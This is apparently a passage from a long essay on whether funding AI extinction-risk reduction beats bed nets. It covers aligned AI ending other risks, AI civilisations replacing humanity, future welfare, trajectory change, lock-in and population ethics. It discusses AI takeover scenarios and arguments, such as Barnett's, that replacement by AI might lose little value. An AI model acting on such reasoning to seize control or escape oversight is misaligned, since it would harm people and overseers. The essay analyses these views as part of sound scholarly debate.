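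### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Many people who work on AI risk expect superintelligence to end the danger instead. If people build one that shares their aims, it might prevent pandemics and wars, stop anyone from building a hostile rival, and keep doing so indefinitely. In a footnote, Thorstad sets this argument aside as too difficult to address in one paper, so his doubts about wisdom, wealth and space do not apply to the possibility that matters most to the donor.

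David Bernard of the research group Rethink Priorities examines it in detail. He lists 18 premises that a strong version of the argument may need, five of which concern what happens after people have built an aligned AI:

- It is capable enough to deal with the other threats to humanity.
- It can defend people against any misaligned AI that someone builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, without drifting or falling to sabotage.
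- No malicious person or group ever controls it.
- No unforeseen danger arrives that it cannot handle.

Each of the ways AI might reduce other risks could fail. A capable AI may still be unable to prevent a war between great powers, and its arrival might speed up an arms race. If attack is easier than defence in biotechnology, safety might depend on monitoring everyone who could make a pathogen, which people may refuse to accept. An AI that follows its owner's instructions is dangerous if the owner is a terrorist.

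Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger comes more from the power superintelligence gives people, including easier access to dangerous technologies, than from AI escaping control. On that view, alignment would remove one threat but could make others worse. Nielsen also argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

Bernard thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low credence, and warns that anyone who relies on it alone must be willing to act on probabilities below 1%. He gives no probability for any single premise and treats the list as provisional. Many of the 18 premises concern other parts of the case, such as whether misaligned AI is a serious threat and whether future lives will be good. How long the future lasts depends only on the five premises about aligned AI and the chance of surviving until it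 exists. If each of the five has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there is a 33% chance that all five are true, which is enough for a thousandfold lead over the nets. At 50% each, the chance is 3% and the lead is about 140-fold.

Bernard also quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a robust state if it survives. Shulman's reasons include the ability of aligned AI to block misaligned AI and "many other things". He adds that a 50% chance of this is nearly as good as certainty when the possible lifespans differ by many powers of ten. The arithmetic is correct, but the difference between 50% and 1% still matters a good deal to someone who uses the restricted population estimate.

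Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that it would be a mistake to apply a 10% risk from AI this century to every later century, even if AI removes no other danger. Nuclear war is a *state risk*, which people run for as long as the weapons exist. AI may instead be a *transition risk*, which they run once, while building superintelligence for the first time. Superintelligence may also be impossible to build, in which case the danger never existed.

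The distinction seriously weakens the Simple Model, because AI is the largest single part of most estimates of present risk. But the other dangers remain. On Ord's figures, they come to about one in fifteen per century, and they would keep the future short unless something else reduced them. Rendall thinks a benevolent superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all competitors might reduce them. Rendall also observes that many of these dangers would probably leave survivors. A nuclear war might kill most people but not everyone, so the risk of extinction per century could be well below one in fifteen.

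### Uncertainty about future risk

Thorstad's results are most damaging to someone who is sure the risk will stay high. Rendall illustrates the effect of doubt with the *Stern Review*, a British government study of the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high.

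Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival they imply, not the rates themselves. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37% at Ng's rate and almost zero at Stern's, so the overall chance is about 18%. Averaging the rates to 0.055% would give a chance of less than half a per cent. Over long periods, nearly all the chance of survival, and nearly all the expected value of the future, comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

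Rendall suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called the figure a subjective judgement but was fairly confident that 0.5% would be too low. With a 5% credence in two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, the donor's billion saves about 40 million lives, 225 times as many as the nets. With a 10% credence, it saves nearly 450 times as many. Both advantages are very large, though smaller than the original 5,500.

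The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies along similar lines in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity survives other threats long enough to reach it. Reducing risk is then about a hundredth as valuable as it would be if surviving this century guaranteed safety. Bentham's Bulldog considers this a minor correction because the possible future population is 10^52. Even a 0.01% chance that this number is right leaves 10^48 expected lives.

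The correction matters less when the population at stake is larger. Under the restricted estimate, a hundredfold reduction cuts AI safety's lead from 5,500 times to 55 times. Under Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 10^18 lives, the same reduction still leaves AI safety hundreds of thousands of times ahead. That estimate already allows somewhat for later disasters, because it gives the Solar System scenario only a one-in-a-billion chance. Thorstad's objection lowers it only if the combined chance of reaching that future and surviving in it is below one in a billion.

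Bentham's Bulldog adds that the future might be enormously valuable even if it isn't long, because a civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years could create vast numbers of happy digital minds. This reply doesn't depend on the time of perils hypothesis, since the growth table shows that rapid growth in value can outweigh even a 20% risk. It assumes that the growth will start soon and that digital minds will have good lives, and it might favour speeding up technology over making it safer.

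A commenter on the same page objects that these replies change the argument. The original argument was that a technology threatens a large future and people should make it safer. In the revised argument, the same technology, used well, will also remove almost every other threat. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible cannot accept this addition, and may already have been the hardest to persuade of the danger.

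Rendall and Bentham's Bulldog are right that a permanent high risk is too uncertain to justify dismissing the long future. The required credence in lasting safety is only 0.2%, and the arguments from aligned AI and from economic growth seem strong enough to support that. A thousandfold lead requires a credence over a hundred times higher, and it assumes that the billion still lowers the risk by one part in 100,000. If the billion now lowers the risk by only an eighth as much, the lead is about 550 times on the restricted estimate, even if the danger is certain to end in two centuries. A larger lead would then require a larger population.

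## Whether extinction loses everything and survival gains everything

The donor's billion does 5,500 times as much good as bed nets only if an AI catastrophe leaves nothing of value behind and a surviving humanity has a future worth having. Both assumptions concern *S* − *C*, the expected value of the future without the catastrophe minus its expected value with it. AI systems that replaced humanity might live well, which would raise *C*. A human future might contain more misery than happiness, which would make *S* negative. And if people can raise *S* directly, doing so could compete with preventing catastrophe as a use of the money.

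### An AI civilisation in humanity's place

A large enough asteroid could end both humanity and any prospect of another civilisation on Earth. Barnett (2026) points out in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that an AI takeover is different, because AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably keep running, build a civilisation of their own and perhaps settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive, but it would not leave the future empty, so Barnett denies that Bostrom's astronomical numbers apply to it.

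In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett asks which moral views support slowing AI down to make it safer. Total utilitarianism counts happy beings of every kind, so it has no built-in preference for humans. Someone who cares only about people alive now has to weigh the danger against the medical progress that a delay would postpone. Barnett finds delay clearly beneficial only on a third view, that the survival of the human species matters for its own sake. On this account, people who defend delay on utilitarian grounds are relying on a preference for their own species that isn't part of utilitarianism.

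Such loyalty need not be mere prejudice. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo describes several theorists who hold that humanity's existence has a "final" value beyond the welfare of future lives. They can say that something is lost when AIs replace humans, even if the AIs flourish. But it is not obvious that this value grows with the number of people, so it cannot easily replace the 10^14 future lives in the donor's calculation.

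Barnett's argument depends on AI successors having lives that matter. Barnett accepts theories of consciousness that allow for conscious computers, and expects advanced AI to be conscious whether or not it shares human goals. Octopuses are probably conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm, so consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Even an AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, might take conscious satisfaction in achieving it, much as people enjoy owning luxury watches. An AI trained on human writing would probably also absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

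Barnett also doubts that people would do much better. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, the most common reason people bring conscious creatures into existence is to use them, as meat farmers do. AI that served human wishes would mostly produce goods for people to consume, and any conscious machines would be a by-product. Barnett sees no reason to expect human consumption to lead to more or happier conscious machines than an AI's projects would.

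These are reasons to doubt which future would be better, and there are such reasons on both sides. Barnett quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks people are too quick to compare AI systems to children. Christiano finds it just as realistic to compare them to companies and to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe to maximise profit. Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett online, suggests that AI minds might have only brief experiences that end with each task, or bursts of agony, and might never build a civilisation.

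AI systems might also behave better than the people who would otherwise hold power. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that future AI will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers can try to avoid rewarding them in AI. But Davidson accepts that the comparison looks much worse for AI if it has taken over. If an AI seizes power against its developers' wishes, their attempts to give it good values have failed in at least one important way.

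### How much replacement would lose

Let *q* be the value of the AI-run future as a fraction of the value of the human one. A catastrophe then loses a fraction (1 − *q*) of the human future's value. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, a billion dollars that lowers the risk by one part in 100,000 saves the equivalent of (1 − *q*) billion lives. The same money spent on the nets saves 180,000.

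| Value of the AI future (*q*) | Gain from the billion, in lives | Multiple of nets |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as the human future is good) | 2 billion | 11,000 |
| 0 (worthless) | 1 billion | 5,500 |
| 0.5 | 500 million | 2,800 |
| 0.9 | 100 million | 550 |
| 0.9998 | 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | −100 million | harmful |

AI safety beats the nets unless *q* is above about 0.9998. The same fraction matters if AI systems take over and let people live, because the AI systems would still decide how to use almost everything. In notes for Redwood Research on AI takeover, Greenblatt writes that such a future would probably be much less good.

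In a reply to Barnett, the commenter Denkenberger draws a similar conclusion. Replacement would be a merely local disaster only if the two futures were equal in value to within one part in a billion, which Denkenberger thinks extremely unlikely. This is true of the futures themselves, but a donor has to act on the expected value of *q*, which can be close to 1 even if no possible future is. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worthless or to be twice as good as a human one. The average is then exactly 1, so preventing the takeover gains nothing in expectation. If the chance that it is worthless is 55% instead, the average falls to 0.9 and spending the billion gains 100 million lives, whereas at 45% the spending does the same amount of harm. So the donor needs a reason to think that the human future would be better, though a small advantage in expectation is enough to beat the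 nets.

Readers who use the restricted estimate because they reject digital minds already have such a reason. They think an AI civilisation would contain nobody, so *q* is about zero. Readers who think AI could flourish should accept much larger population estimates. With 10^18 lives at stake, AI safety does more good than the nets if the human future is better than the AI future by two parts in 100 million. Barnett's argument is therefore most threatening to someone who takes digital minds seriously and has no view about whether humans or AI would use the future better.

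Some forms of human extinction would leave no AI successors. Toby Tremlett notes in another reply to Barnett that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could look after themselves. The power stations would then fail, and the AI would stop too. How likely extinction is depends partly on what counts as survival. In an online debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) asked participants to compare preventing the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth with improving the future. A participant posting as "finm" counted surviving AI as life and put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at roughly 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who thinks AI successors probably would not matter morally, put the risk from AI at about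 90% without a global ban on superintelligence.

Barnett also answers Denkenberger that if people are bound to lose control eventually, preventing a takeover now only extends human rule for a very short time compared with the life of the universe. Denkenberger replies that the stakes are still astronomical even if eventual loss of control is 99.9999999% likely. That depends on the size of the future population. On the restricted estimate, a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting human control reduces the number of future lives gained by spending a billion dollars from a billion to one. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 lives, the same spending still gains ten billion lives. With *q* at zero, the restricted case needs roughly a 1 in 5,500 chance that control will last.

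Some critics think the comparison shows what is wrong with impartial reasoning. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that utilitarian beliefs inside AI companies threaten humanity, because someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing may accept a risk of human extinction to do so. The essay cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to AIs with an enormous capacity for wellbeing and 0.01% to humans. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and the essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the influential people it names want humanity to die out.

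AI Frontiers prefers a theory called Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely they are connected to us, and so gives people a strong reason to resist replacement. But someone born a million years from now has hardly any connection with anyone alive today, so the theory also seems to give little weight to most of the future lives that made AI safety look thousands of times better than nets. A donor who takes the total view to count those lives also has to accept that it doesn't matter which species lives them.

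### Whether a human future would be good on balance

Preventing extinction makes matters worse if the life that follows is likely to be bad. The Sentience Institute points out that prioritising extinction risk assumes that human survival and settlement of space have a highly positive expected value. The fullest defence of a positive expected value is *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018).

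Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by projecting today's world into space. For every person there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. They judge that human welfare is positive on average, since most people report being content with their lives, and that the welfare of farmed animals is probably negative. They are unsure about wild animals, but most small ones live very briefly and die painfully.

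The total then depends on how to weigh one kind of creature against another, and nobody knows the right way to do that. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, space settlement has a positive value if animals count in proportion to their number of neurons, and a negative value if they count in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth as much under the first rule and a thousandth as much under the second, which is enough for the suffering of vast numbers of small animals to outweigh human happiness.

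This kind of projection assumes that settlers would take today's animals with them. Animal farming may well decline as meat substitutes improve, although meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore put more weight on what future people will want. People with powerful technology might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about things that seem neutral to us, or want exactly what we think is bad. The last is by far the least likely, because there are vastly more ways to differ from someone than to be their exact opposite. If some future people aim at what is good and hardly any aim at what is bad, powerful technology should do more good than harm.

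The weak point in this argument is unintended harm. Factory farmers want cheap meat and don't wish to hurt animals, yet animals suffer on an enormous scale. Future people might create digital minds for work, experiments or entertainment, and these minds could far outnumber their makers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not know whether such minds would be happy by default. They hope that a little concern for them would do much to improve their lives, since designers would not be bound by the evolutionary pressures that may have made animal pain more intense than pleasure. They also expect people to build more minds to create happiness than to create misery. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most, but not an overwhelming majority, of the views that judge outcomes by welfare.

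Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose the future holds ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. It is good overall if the two count equally, but bad if suffering counts more than ten times as much. Some of these views hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, which implies that even a wonderful future is bad if it contains a small share of torment. Defenders can add that a good life needs freedom, friendship, variety and much else, whereas severe pain alone can make a life terrible. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, replying to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, give reasons why reducing extinction risk could do harm in expectation.

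Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser who took part in the debate that Tremlett organised, is drawn to both positions. John gives little priority to preventing vast suffering, because such suffering seems likely to account for a very small share of how our descendants use their resources. But John is less sure about extreme cases, finding the prospect of maximum pleasure unexciting and the prospect of maximum suffering awful.

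A common reply to pessimists is that survival keeps options open, because later generations will know more and can decide against settling space if they find that it would be bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this *option value* little weight. They argue that people who cared enough to stop would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway, and that cruel or indifferent rulers would not stop. They put the option at 0.07 on a scale where their 90% range for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* builds on the same point and recommends spending some resources on preventing the worst outcomes in advance. It does not recommend making extinction more likely.

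Pessimists have a better reason to want humanity to survive if whatever came next would be worse. Suppose that after human extinction, others would settle the same region with probability *p* and make it *x* times as bad as humans would. Human survival then reduces expected harm if *px* is greater than 1. After an asteroid strike, *p* might be 30%, so the others would have to be more than three times as bad. After an AI takeover, *p* is close to 1 because the AI is already here, so it would only have to be slightly worse than humans. A pessimist could therefore reject spending to prevent asteroid strikes but support work to make an AI takeover less likely.

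Optimists also have to adjust the calculation. If a human future has a 60% chance of being very good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is a fifth that of a future certain to be very good. If an AI catastrophe would leave nothing, the advantage of reducing AI risk over buying nets falls from 5,500 times to 1,100 times. A donor with this outlook might do more good by raising the 60% chance of a very good future than by making survival slightly more likely.

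### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi build on that alternative to argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. They accept that the far future may matter most, but argue that people can improve it in many ways besides preventing catastrophe.

They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b* in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Measured from a catastrophe worth zero, the action adds:

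(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first part is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making a surviving future better. Maxipok is based only on existential impact.

Maxipok can conflict with maximising expected value. Suppose small terrorist groups have gained biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural diversity and entrench more authoritarian rule, making the future permanently 5% less valuable. If survival without the world government has a value of 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, yet Maxipok still recommends the world government because it removes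 the extinction risk. In this case, any permanent loss of more than 1% of the future's value would outweigh the benefit of removing that risk.

For the donor too, if a catastrophe leaves nothing and survival is likely, a project that makes the surviving future one part in 100,000 better does about as much good as one that cuts the risk by one part in 100,000. On the restricted estimate, both would do about 5,500 times as much good as the nets. Trajectory changes are therefore consistent with strong longtermism but cast doubt on the claim that reducing AI extinction risk beats everything else. Nobody has shown that a billion dollars could improve the future by that much, but estimates of how much the same money spent on AI safety would cut the risk are also guesses.

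### Whether surviving futures are nearly all alike

Maxipok would still be a good guide if trajectory impact were always negligible. MacAskill and Assadi use the name *Dichotomy* for the main assumption that would make it negligible. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with little or no value and the other with very high value, with hardly any in between, and nothing we do can change this. The only useful thing we could do would then be to move probability from the bad cluster to the good one. They examine three reasons for believing Dichotomy.

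One is that any decent civilisation might improve until it was close to ideal. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time, and MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity capturing whatever comes near enough. If so, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

Economics offers some support for this convergence. Suppose people get satisfaction *f*(*x*) from spending *x* on themselves, which rises more slowly as *x* grows, and *g*(*y*) from spending *y* on moral aims, which rises in proportion to *y*. If *f*(*x*) is 1,000 ln *x* and *g*(*y*) is *y*, another unit of personal spending adds 1,000/*x*, while another unit of moral spending always adds 1. People would therefore spend their first 1,000 units on themselves and the rest on moral aims. Even those with weak moral motives would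 spend nearly all of a vast fortune on moral aims.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that the moral aims may be mistaken. For example, future people might fill the galaxy with temples to a god who does not exist. Some selfish desires don't level off either, such as a wish to live as long as possible. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or take steps never to find out. These examples show that convergence is not inevitable, though not how common it would be.

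Another defence of Dichotomy is that value may have a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it. Hardly anyone would give up a world where a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with war over and nature restored, for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. This suggests that such a world has a good share of the greatest possible value. A ceiling on value is also one answer to puzzles about tiny chances of enormous goods.

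But the ceiling has to be in the right place. If it is too high, surviving futures will differ greatly in how close they come to it. If it is so low that today's world has nearly reached it, survival can add little value. Badness has no similar limit, because a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. Surviving futures could therefore vary enormously in how bad they are, which contradicts Dichotomy. Humans could in principle reach around 10^22 star systems. If one happy solar system is close to the best possible outcome, a chance of much more than one in 10^22 that all those systems become hells makes the expected value of survival negative. That would be an argument for extinction, contrary to what defenders of Maxipok want.

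The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other likely use that only futures devoted to it count for much. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical product of this best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. In their precise version of the claim, ordinary positive uses of resources are, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the best ones.

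MacAskill and Assadi's evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than their physical causes, and pleasure may do the same. People also seem reluctant to swap ten years at the level of their best experiences for three days of the best possible experience and ten years of nothing much. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so this reluctance suggests they do not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better. Since humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible, this evidence reveals little about what other minds could feel, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

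Their more general reply works even if valorium exists. Different groups may divide up space, and some may produce valorium while others don't. If the producers control 30% of resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value, and a small change in their share changes the total. Critics in the online discussion answered that differences between a vast number of groups would average out, making the total hard to influence. Persuading one group among millions would achieve little, but rules for dividing up space could affect them all.

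Uncertainty also counts against Maxipok. Someone who is 80% confident in Dichotomy still has a 20% credence that trajectory changes matter. In the world-government case, a 20% chance of losing 5% of the future's value is an expected loss of 1%, which cancels the benefit of removing the 1% extinction risk. This reasoning fails if far more value is at stake when Dichotomy is true than when it is false. MacAskill and Assadi concede that some ways of comparing moral theories imply this for the valorium view. But they distrust those methods, which would give even more weight to theories on which the best use of resources is 100,000 or ten billion times better than the rest.

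### Lock-in

A trajectory change is worth making only if it lasts. Perhaps the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, including those of dictatorships and world wars. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would not support Maxipok, because we would then have reason to prevent only the extinction of the whole civilisation that humans began. AI systems that killed everyone could continue that civilisation, so this narrower rule would not favour AI alignment.

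MacAskill and Assadi also think civilisation could undergo *lock-in*, which means entering a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or one that leads to such a state. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI as capable as people could enforce a constitution indefinitely by checking itself against stored copies. Space settlement could have a similar effect if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack across light-years. The first group to claim each region could then keep it and preserve its own values there.

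Earlier events could matter by shaping what gets locked in. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and still be in charge when AI makes the regime permanent. MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying decisions that would lock in an outcome, for instance with treaties that expire unless governments renew them or a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Where a decision can't wait, they want power spread widely, more moral debate beforehand, and humble people designing the institutions.

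Locked-in values might not stay fixed. Critics online pointed out that an AI ruler would keep learning about the world, and new evidence or concepts might change how it understood its own goals. In the debate that Tremlett organised, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that extinction is plainly permanent, while the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions are far more likely to fade unless lock-in is near. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction this century is at least as likely as lock-in, while MacAskill thought lock-in was more likely, but neither offered a calculation.

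### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Several critics of the essay objected that exceptions do not refute Maxipok, since Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb. One case where it gives the wrong answer does not show that people would do better with another rule, and they would need practical guidance on finding the better actions. Critics also noted that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent. These are good reasons to keep Maxipok in some negotiations, but they are weaker reasons for a donor who can compare individual projects and consider both parts of the formula.

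Another critic proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would eliminate more than 90% of the possible value. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already fall under Maxipok. But this defends Maxipok by counting bad constitutions and unfair divisions of space as existential catastrophes, and it gives no special priority to preventing human extinction.

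MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the far future to work on what they call grand challenges, events where the surrounding decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. That 0.1% is a hundred times the effect of the donor's billion spent on AI safety, so spending a billion dollars on a grand challenge would do as much good if it had a 1% chance of changing such a decision from the worse choice to the better one. Two of their examples, the rights of digital minds and the institutions that govern powerful AI, are about AI but not mainly about extinction.

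MacAskill thinks this work will stay far more neglected than preventing extinction. In Tremlett's symposium, he used the American government's value of around $10 million per life to calculate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. But few people would pay anything to see distant stars put to their best use. Tremlett and another participant doubted that a figure designed for much smaller decisions could be used to estimate what people would pay to prevent extinction.

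Even so, existing people have a strong interest in staying alive, and most have no comparable interest in who governs the galaxy. It is uncertain whether money can affect who governs it, but MacAskill recalls being very sceptical about AI safety for the same reason, before years of research and new organisations made it possible to fund useful work. Tyler John described trajectory changes as "longterm power grabs" by people with a particular set of values. If that is right, a donor who funds them needs to be confident in those values as well as in the project, because a lasting mistake would do as much harm as a lasting improvement would do good.

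## Whether lives that never begin count as a loss

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would end about eight billion lives. On the restricted estimate, it would also prevent 10^14 births, or 12,500 for every person killed. Almost all of AI safety's 5,500-fold lead over the nets therefore comes from people who will exist only if humanity survives. If only people alive today count, spending the donor's billion on AI safety saves about 80,000 lives in expectation, fewer than half as many as spending it on nets.

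### Making people happy and making happy people

Many people would give a lot to save a stranger but see no loss when someone is never conceived. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this attitude from the 1960s onwards, and in *On the survival of mankind* (1983) he argued that we have no basic obligation to keep the species going. He reasoned that people who do not exist cannot join a social contract or hold rights against us, and that a utilitarian may care only about those who will actually exist. John Broome used the name "intuition of neutrality" for the related idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

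A couple who know that their child would live in constant pain have a strong reason not to conceive, but a couple who could have a happy child and decide against it seem to do nothing wrong. Philosophers call this the *procreation asymmetry*, and *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with stating it first. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) explains its appeal by saying that someone with a miserable life can complain about having been created, but when a happy person is never created, nobody exists to complain.

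The asymmetry concerns what people ought to do, so it does not by itself show that a missing happy life is no loss. Giving a kidney to a stranger is good but not required, and the same might be true of having a child who would be happy. The view that adding a happy life is neither good nor bad would undermine the donor's calculation more, but it is also harder to reconcile with ordinary comparisons between outcomes.

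### Two problems for neutrality

Suppose a government can use up a natural resource quickly or conserve it. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries entirely different people will exist depending on the policy. Under rapid use, the people alive then have a welfare of 40, and under conservation, 80. Rapid use is worse for none of them, because the people with a welfare of 40 have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that rapid use is no worse than conservation, which hardly anyone believes. Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

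A defender of neutrality can reply that the quality of future lives matters, whoever lives them, even if the number of lives does not. Thomas calls this a "wide" view, as opposed to a "narrow" one, which protects only particular people. A wide view handles the resource case correctly, but its defenders still have to explain why replacing a modest life with a better one is an improvement if adding the better one is not.

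Broome objects that neutrality conflicts with ordinary rankings of better and worse. In this example, Ben exists whether or not Ann is born.

| Outcome | Ben's welfare | Ann's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | never born |
| B | 50 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 30 |

B and C each differ from A only by adding Ann, who is happy in both, so neutrality seems to make each of them exactly as good as A. B and C must then be equally good, yet B is much better for Ann than C and no worse for Ben.

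The usual reply is that neutral does not mean equally good. A career in music may be neither better nor worse than one in law, and a small pay rise for the lawyer need not make law the better career. If A is hard to compare with both B and C in this way, B can still be better than C. But this kind of neutrality can cancel out real harms, a problem Broome calls "greediness". *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) discusses this objection. Two more outcomes show what it could mean for extinction. In E, a catastrophe cuts Ben's welfare to 40 and Ann is never born. In D, Ben has 39 and Ann has 60.

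C looks better than E, since Ben has ten more units and Ann is happy. D looks better than C, because Ann gains 30 and Ben loses only 11. If both judgements are right, D is better than E. But D is worse than E for Ben, and the only other difference is that Ann exists, which does not count as an improvement under neutrality. Someone who accepts neutrality and still ranks D above C must therefore give up the claim that C is better than E, even though the catastrophe harms Ben and helps nobody. With eight billion Bens and trillions of Anns, the same reasoning would prevent them from calling survival better than extinction. They could instead deny that Ann's gain outweighs Ben's loss, but this is harder when there are thousands of Anns for every Ben.

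### The price of counting every life

The total view avoids these problems by counting every happy life as an addition. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion units, and a trillion people with a welfare of 2 each have two trillion. The total view therefore ranks the second population higher, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. It matters for the donor's choice because the largest population estimates are based on people filling all the available room, and people in crowded populations may not live well. If each future life contained a hundredth of the welfare that a child gains by being saved by nets, AI safety would still do 55 times as much good as nets on the total view.

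On the average view, an outcome is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose the 120 billion people born so far average 10 units and 10^14 future people would average 50. Survival would raise the average from 10 to almost 50, so lowering extinction risk by one part in 100,000 raises the expected average by about 0.0004. Bed nets that give 180,000 children 40 more units each raise it far less, because their benefit is averaged over everyone who ever lives. If extinction risk starts at 0.1%, AI safety raises the expected average about 3,000 times as much as the nets do. Increasing the future population to 10^24 slightly more than doubles that ratio, whereas on the total view it multiplies AI safety's advantage by ten billion.

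Thomas uses general principles about risk to derive another way of applying the average view to uncertain outcomes, which is to divide expected total welfare by the expected number of people. If survival is already likely, that figure is close to 50 whatever the donor does, and AI safety's lead over the nets drops to about seven. If future people would have lower average welfare than past people, adding them lowers the overall average, and both versions count that in favour of extinction. It is hard to see why the happiness of the ancient Egyptians should matter to whether humanity ought to continue.

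Critical-level views value a new life at its welfare minus some positive threshold. With a threshold of 20, a life at 50 counts for 30, which cuts AI safety's lead by two-fifths. With a threshold of 60, the same life counts for −10, so preventing extinction does more harm the more such people it allows to be born. These views avoid the repugnant conclusion, but Fanciullo notes that they have "sadistic" implications. If the threshold is 20, adding a hundred people at 15 makes the world worse by 500 units, while adding one person in torment at −400 makes it worse by only 420.

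A more moderate position gives new lives some weight, but less than existing ones. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, finds it plausible that coming into existence with a happy life is a benefit, and that this may give others at least a weak reason to bring it about. If starting a happy life matters a hundredth as much as saving one, AI safety's lead falls from 5,500 times to about 56. Spending the billion on AI safety also saves 80,000 people alive today, which is 100,000 fewer than the nets would save. The new lives only have to make up that difference, so the nets win only if the weight is below about one in 10,000. With 10^18 future lives, a weight of one in a million still leaves AI safety about 56 times ahead. The size of the future population therefore matters unless new happy lives get no weight at all.

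### What the asymmetry implies about extinction

In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) tries to justify giving no weight to lives that never begin. On this account, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing, so they give us no reason to create more people, just as the duty to keep promises gives us no reason to make more promises. Creating a miserable person breaks this conditional requirement, like making a promise one will have to break, while creating nobody satisfies it. If someone is going to exist in any case, we have reason to prefer the better life, which answers the non-identity problem.

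In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but dispute how much it explains. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick slides between two meanings of "state-regarding reasons", the kind of reason his account rejects. Even if the account succeeds, it has the awkward consequence that an empty world satisfies its conditional requirement perfectly, while a long future will almost certainly violate it for some people.

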